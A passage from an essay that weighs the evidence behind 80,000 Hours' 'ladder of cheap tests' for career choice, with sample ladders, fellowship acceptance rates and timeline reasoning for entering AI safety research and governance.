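The conversations on the ladder are similar to realistic job previews, in which an employer tells candidates about the bad parts of a job as well as the good. Jean Phillips's 1998 meta-analysis of 40 studies linked previews to slightly better performance and slightly lower turnover, with correlations of only about 0.05. A later meta-analysis by David Earnest, David Allen and Ronald Landis (2011) suggests that previews reduce turnover mainly because they make the employer seem honest. That benefit would not carry over to someone who hears the same facts from a stranger at another firm. But people usually receive a preview after applying, when they have already narrowed their options, and accurate information may change more decisions earlier on.

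Levitt's coin-flip experiment is relevant to the decision to quit. He recruited people through his website who faced dilemmas ranging from divorce to a new hair colour (NBER, *To Change, or Not to Change?*, 2016). A coin flip determined whether each person was advised to change. The advice was random because people who choose to change might be happier than those who don't for other reasons. Levitt (2021), in *Heads or Tails*, found that people advised to make an important change were more likely to make it, and were happier six months later.

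This is good evidence that people who are torn about a major change tend to be too cautious. It supports leaving a trial that is going only moderately well, which 80,000 Hours also recommends. But Levitt measured self-reported happiness and followed people for only six months, so the experiment doesn't show whether they performed better in what they did next. It also didn't test whether investigating a career first leads to a better choice.

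80,000 Hours also cites research on "hot streaks", periods in which someone produces several of their best works close together. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), by Lu Liu and colleagues, covers more than 2,000 artists, 4,000 film directors and 20,000 scientists, and uses machine learning to measure how varied each person's work was over time. People tended to work on a wider range of styles or topics than usual before a hot streak, and on a narrower range once it began. Hot streaks were closely linked to exploring and then focusing, but not to either one alone.

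The study fits 80,000 Hours' general advice to explore and then commit, but it is weak evidence for the ladder. Because the study was observational, a third factor, such as growing confidence or funding, could have led to both the focus and the success. The subjects were also exploring within a profession they had already entered. A painter trying several styles over five years is doing something very different from a student spending forty hours finding out about painting.

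None of this research tests the ladder itself, and in its guide 80,000 Hours cites no study comparing people who used the ladder with similar people who did not. The results it reports are mostly about changed plans. In the 2016 book, Todd writes that when the team taught the material in an afternoon, often more than half of attendees changed what they intended to do with their lives. This shows that the advice is persuasive. To find out whether the new plans were better, researchers would have to offer the ladder to a random half of a group of undecided people and compare how both halves were doing several years later.

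## How does the method work for people entering AI safety and governance?

AI now ranks first in 80,000 Hours' recommendations, and the two best-known ways to work on it are technical safety research and governance. Technical safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from behaving dangerously, mostly by running experiments on existing models. People in AI governance work on the laws, policies and institutions that shape how companies and governments develop AI.

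### A ladder for technical research

The ladder below mostly follows 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, with programme lengths and pay from 2026.

| Rung | Time | Money | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core readings | About 24 hours | Free | Do these problems interest me, and do I find the risks plausible? |
| Introductory course with exercises | Days to weeks | Free if self-taught | Can I learn the programming and machine learning? |
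| Small experiment, then a replication of a published result | A weekend, then 10–100 hours or more | Little besides computing | Can I get an experiment to work, and do I like the process? |
| Mentored programme | 9–12 weeks full time | Usually paid | Does an experienced researcher think my work is good? |
| Job or PhD | Years (4–6 for a PhD) | Paid | Can I keep doing this well? |

A complete beginner can start by writing a short Python program, which takes less than 20 minutes. 80,000 Hours warns that enjoyment sometimes comes only after expertise, so a frustrating first week is poor evidence that the career is a bad fit.

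Employers have published rough pass marks for the third rung. Google DeepMind's safety team wrote that it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A similar standard from a hiring manager at Anthropic was to add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. These standards are useful because people can know in advance what counts as success. But a full replication is no longer a quick test, since 300 hours is almost eight weeks of full-time work. 80,000 Hours recommends asking for feedback on the choice of paper before spending more than about 100 hours on it. For theoretical research, it suggests spending 10 to 100 hours reading about one topic and then the same amount of time trying to come up with new ideas. Ten hours of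 each is enough for a first attempt.

The best-known mentored programme is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with researchers at places such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For its ten-week autumn 2026 programme, MATS offered $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. This makes the fourth rung affordable for people who couldn't take an unpaid internship, provided they can leave their job. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. Many of them might have entered it anyway, since MATS selects people who are already promising.

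People who can get into a leading PhD programme have usually tested their fit for research quite thoroughly already. 80,000 Hours estimates that a top-20 machine-learning programme expects something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. For people who are unsure whether they want to lead research, 80,000 Hours suggests a research assistant job. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* adds that a PhD is sometimes worth starting but not finishing, for example if a good research job comes up.

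### A ladder for governance

| Rung | Time | Money | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an AI law and write a view on it | A weekend | Free | Do the details of policy hold my attention? |
| Follow a committee debate and draft a speech | A weekend | Free | Do I enjoy political argument? |
| Talk to 20–30 people in policy | 10–15 hours, at half an hour each | Free, apart from travel | Which roles could I get, and would I like the culture? |
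| Publish a short brief | One to four weeks | Free | Do people who know the subject find my analysis useful? |
| Fellowship | Nine weeks to three months, full time | Usually funded | Can I do the work under supervision? |

The first two rungs come from *Two cheap ways to test your fit for policy work*. Its example is the European Union's AI Act, which is more than 100 pages long but has a core of only 20 or 30. The reader decides what is strong and weak in the law and what they would change, then notices which parts of the exercise engaged them. The quality of their opinion matters little at this stage. A commenter on the post worries that people will find the legal language slow to read, as everyone does, and wrongly conclude that they are too stupid for policy.

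80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says that 20 to 30 informational chats are not unusual for someone breaking into a new part of Washington, while the general ladder includes only four conversations. The larger number makes sense because building relationships is a large part of the job, so the conversations give people a sample of the work as well as information about it. People who come to dread these conversations may not enjoy working in Congress.

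Some tests in this field have lasting effects. Todd's 2016 ladder included volunteering on a political campaign, but many government jobs are partisan, and 80,000 Hours now warns that even past donations can associate a person with one party. A published brief also stays public. A course is a lower-risk way to get practice and feedback. For example, BlueDot, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety, offers one on frontier AI governance that takes six days full time.

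At the top of the ladder, GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* offered three months on a governance research project. Even the selection process can be informative. Applicants to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* first send a written application, and some then take a 20-minute reasoning test. The later stages are a paid work test and an interview.

### Are there enough worked examples?

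The career coach Lynette, whose forum essay on career decisions was mentioned earlier, complains that 80,000 Hours tells people to look for ways to test their uncertainties but gives only one example. Lynette's own investigation of AI journalism is a fuller example. Lynette first read a career profile and a few posts, which suggested that journalism could be worthwhile, and then learned from conversations at a conference how much of the job is interviewing. Lynette next tried to draft a blog post every day for a week and failed, but learned little because blogging is too different from journalism. A better test would have been to take the headline of a short published article, write the piece in a day and compare it with the original.

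Next, Lynette pitched articles to news outlets and got no replies. This was also weak evidence, since even established freelancers get replies to only about 20% of pitches. However, Lynette enjoyed pitching, and learned that others had already published every idea, which undermined the plan to do good by raising awareness of AI. The last test was an application to the Tarbell Fellowship, a journalism programme whose selection process included work tests.

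Lynette also recommends AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's rule of starting with the steps that reveal the most per hour. Suppose a 30-minute step has a 10% chance of ending a project and a four-hour step has a 60% chance. Doing the short step first saves 24 minutes on average (10% of four hours), while doing the long step first saves 18 (60% of 30 minutes). If the long step took only two hours, it should go first, so the shortest test is not always the best one to start with. In US policy, an obvious first step is to check the citizenship rules, which takes minutes and rules out most federal jobs for non-citizens.

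Another forum user proposed that 80,000 Hours publish a standard series of quick tests for each priority path. For technical safety, the first test might be to learn basic programming and then try to solve coding puzzles in about half an hour each. A summer of this could save years of study, but only if the puzzles measure the right skill.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores on a commercial coding test with the ratings that mentors later gave to those who got in. In three cohorts of 57 to 71 fellows, the correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, which average about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14. The range restriction problem is severe here, because MATS had used the test to choose the fellows, and those with low scores presumably had other strengths. The test may still identify people who can't program, but it seems to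 be a poor guide to which capable programmers will do good research. A standard series of tests would therefore need tasks much closer to research.

### Moving into AI work within months

In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode from May 2026, Todd described a quicker sequence that people have used to move into AI risk work:

1. Take a crash course in the main problems, proposed solutions and organisations, using a short reading list and a BlueDot course.
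2. Choose a broad path, such as operations, communications, policy or technical research.
3. Talk to as many people as possible, especially at organisations that might be a good match.
4. Apply for as many jobs and fellowships as possible.
5. Use any spare time for a portfolio project to show employers.

Todd's sequence keeps the reading, greatly expands the conversations, and drops the friend's outside view. The project becomes optional and runs in parallel with the applications. The purpose of these steps also changes. Todd suggests that newcomers ask people in the field which next step would most help them become a strong candidate for a particular job in three months. That is a good question for someone who has already decided to apply, but someone still deciding would do better to ask what makes people leave.

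In Todd's sequence, people reassess whether to continue only after the applications. Those with offers choose the best one and review their plans in a year or two. Those without offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, such as in a startup or government, or stay in their job and help by donating, explaining the risks to others or building political support.

Qureshi, who hosted the episode, recommends a more detailed guide by the 80,000 Hours adviser Matt Beard, *How to get into AI safety in 3 months*. Beard keeps more of the original ladder and uses the phrase "ladder of cheap tests". He advises people to start by reading for a couple of dozen hours, until they could talk with someone in the field for half an hour and seem to understand the core problems. They then try experiments that take a weekend or a few evenings, such as responding to a think tank report or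 building a data dashboard, and drop the kinds of work that make them miserable. After that they apply for jobs, with about a quarter of applications going to dream jobs, half to their main target and the rest to safer jobs that build skills.

Three months is ambitious, because 24 hours of reading would take almost seven weeks at the half-hour a day Beard suggests, and people would have to start the other steps before finishing the reading. Beard observes that almost everyone he advised who found AI safety work had followed these steps. That doesn't show how often the steps succeed, because it leaves out people who followed them and found nothing. Beard acknowledges that some people will first need a year in an ordinary job, such as software engineering or congressional staffing.

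### What a rejection means when places are scarce

The middle of both ladders is very crowded. MATS made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or roughly 5%, according to its unsigned analysis of admissions (MATS, 2026). Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London that covers both technical and policy work, accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1–5%. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage that year).

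At these rates, many rejected applicants could have done the work well. About 600 people reached the final stage in summer 2026. If 240 of them could have done the work well, MATS would have had to reject half of those 240 even with perfect judgment. Selection is also far from perfect. In earlier cohorts, all the information in the applications together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, equivalent to correlations of about 0.28 to 0.58.

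Applicants can learn more from how far they got before being rejected. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong track, and long shots. Many organisations send all of them the same letter, and almost all letters advise applying again. A few organisations are more helpful. The training programme ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, and MATS sent detailed comments on a work test to one of the author's colleagues, who had reached the third round. The post also arranges programmes in a grid by track and level, so that someone rejected by MATS can look for a less advanced programme in the same track.

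Trying again can work. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 15.2% of returning applicants were ranked by at least one mentor group, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Some of this difference probably arises because discouraged applicants don't come back, so it doesn't show that a second attempt more than doubles anyone's chances.

Applications also take time. MATS says its form takes one to two hours, but *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records 22 hours spent on one unsuccessful application, including 13 on forms for particular mentors and three on a work test. That is almost as long as the first four rungs of the general ladder. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* argues that applying is often worthwhile anyway, because a person's own chances may be well above average. This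 argument is more convincing for someone with time to spare than for someone who would have to give up another application.

Ten applications with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance of at least one offer if the results were independent. The real chance is probably lower, because the same weaknesses count against a person each time. Ten applications at 22 hours each would also take longer than a four-week project, although applicants can reuse many of their answers. Applying to a few programmes with work tests is a reasonable way to test fit, but by the tenth application a person is mostly looking for a job.

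### What a short project measures when AI can do the work

AI agents can now do much of a short coding or writing project, so a finished product is weaker evidence of its author's ability. Employers already see the effect in applications. *How to ride the tidal wave of applications*, published by ISE, a British association of graduate employers, quotes a survey which found that 70% of job seekers in 2025 used AI to find and apply for roles.

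MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that AI-detection software flagged at least one answer from 37% of its summer 2026 applicants. On the question that most people answered, at least one mentor group ranked 9.7% of those whose answer looked human, compared with 5.1% of those whose answer looked AI-written. The detector makes mistakes, particularly with people who write in a second language and use AI for editing. The analysis also can't show whether reviewers penalised AI text or whether the flagged applicants were weaker in other ways, but it gives no sign that having AI write answers helped.

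These figures are about written answers, so they are only indirect evidence about coding projects. But the older pass marks for replications clearly need rethinking. Someone who has an agent reproduce a paper in two days has not shown what DeepMind's safety team was looking for when it asked for a few hundred hours of work, and may not have learned whether they like debugging.

Avoiding AI completely would make the test less realistic, since researchers use these tools every day. Qureshi notes that engineers who review AI-generated code are busier than ever. A better project would let agents write the routine code and test the person on the work that remains, such as choosing a question, noticing when a result is wrong and defending the decisions to a researcher. A weekend is now long enough to try several small experiments this way, although this rung has also become harder to interpret.

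People who also want to use the project to get a job should check the employer's rules. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test of research judgement, taken by about 394 finalists, in which graders could label an applicant "Cheated" for misusing AI tools.

### How much time is there to explore?

Todd considers three scenarios. AI systems might automate AI research within a couple of years, leading to AI that can do almost any job by about 2030. Bottlenecks might delay this until the early 2030s, or progress might level off for several decades. The more time people have before such AI arrives, the more worthwhile it is to explore and build skills.

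Some people think everyone should plan for the shortest scenario, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would matter more. If that scenario doesn't happen, they can usually change their plans later. Todd replies that this doesn't suit everyone. A new student may not graduate before 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much. The student should therefore give more weight to the middle scenario, while the senior official can concentrate on the shortest.

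In Todd's account, a person's ability to help rises over time while the value of a given amount of help falls, and the best time to act depends on both. By a rough calculation, if ten years of preparation would make the student ten times as useful, their usefulness grows by about 26% a year. Another year of preparation is then worthwhile as long as that value falls by less than about 21%. For an official who improves by only 3% a year, the limit is about 3%.

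Whether the student should start work now or keep learning depends on the forecast. Todd cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put a 60% chance on automated AI research by the end of 2028. If the chance is the same each year from May 2026, it is almost 30% a year. If nobody could help after AI research is automated, even the student should start at once. If people can still do useful work during and after that change, or if Clark is too confident, the student has a good reason to keep learning.

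80,000 Hours' technical review takes a more relaxed view of PhDs. It argues that fit matters more than a delay of a few years, that students can do useful research during the degree, and that they can drop out if AI advances faster than expected. Alex Lawsen, whose post on the subject the review recommends, also thinks short timelines need not mean starting AI work immediately. But much of the review dates from 2023, and it discusses transformative AI arriving by the end of the 2030s. If work loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, work that starts after a five-year PhD is worth a third as much, so the degree would have to make someone three times as effective to make up for the delay. Useful research during the PhD would reduce the improvement needed, which makes the choice of topic and supervisor more important than it used to be.

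Short AI timelines are little reason to skip the lower rungs. Even if work loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, a four-week project reduces the value of a person's later work by less than 2%. Programme dates can cause much longer delays. For example, MATS opens applications for summer 2027 on 17 December 2026, and the programme starts on 1 June, so people in a hurry should look up deadlines before they begin the reading.
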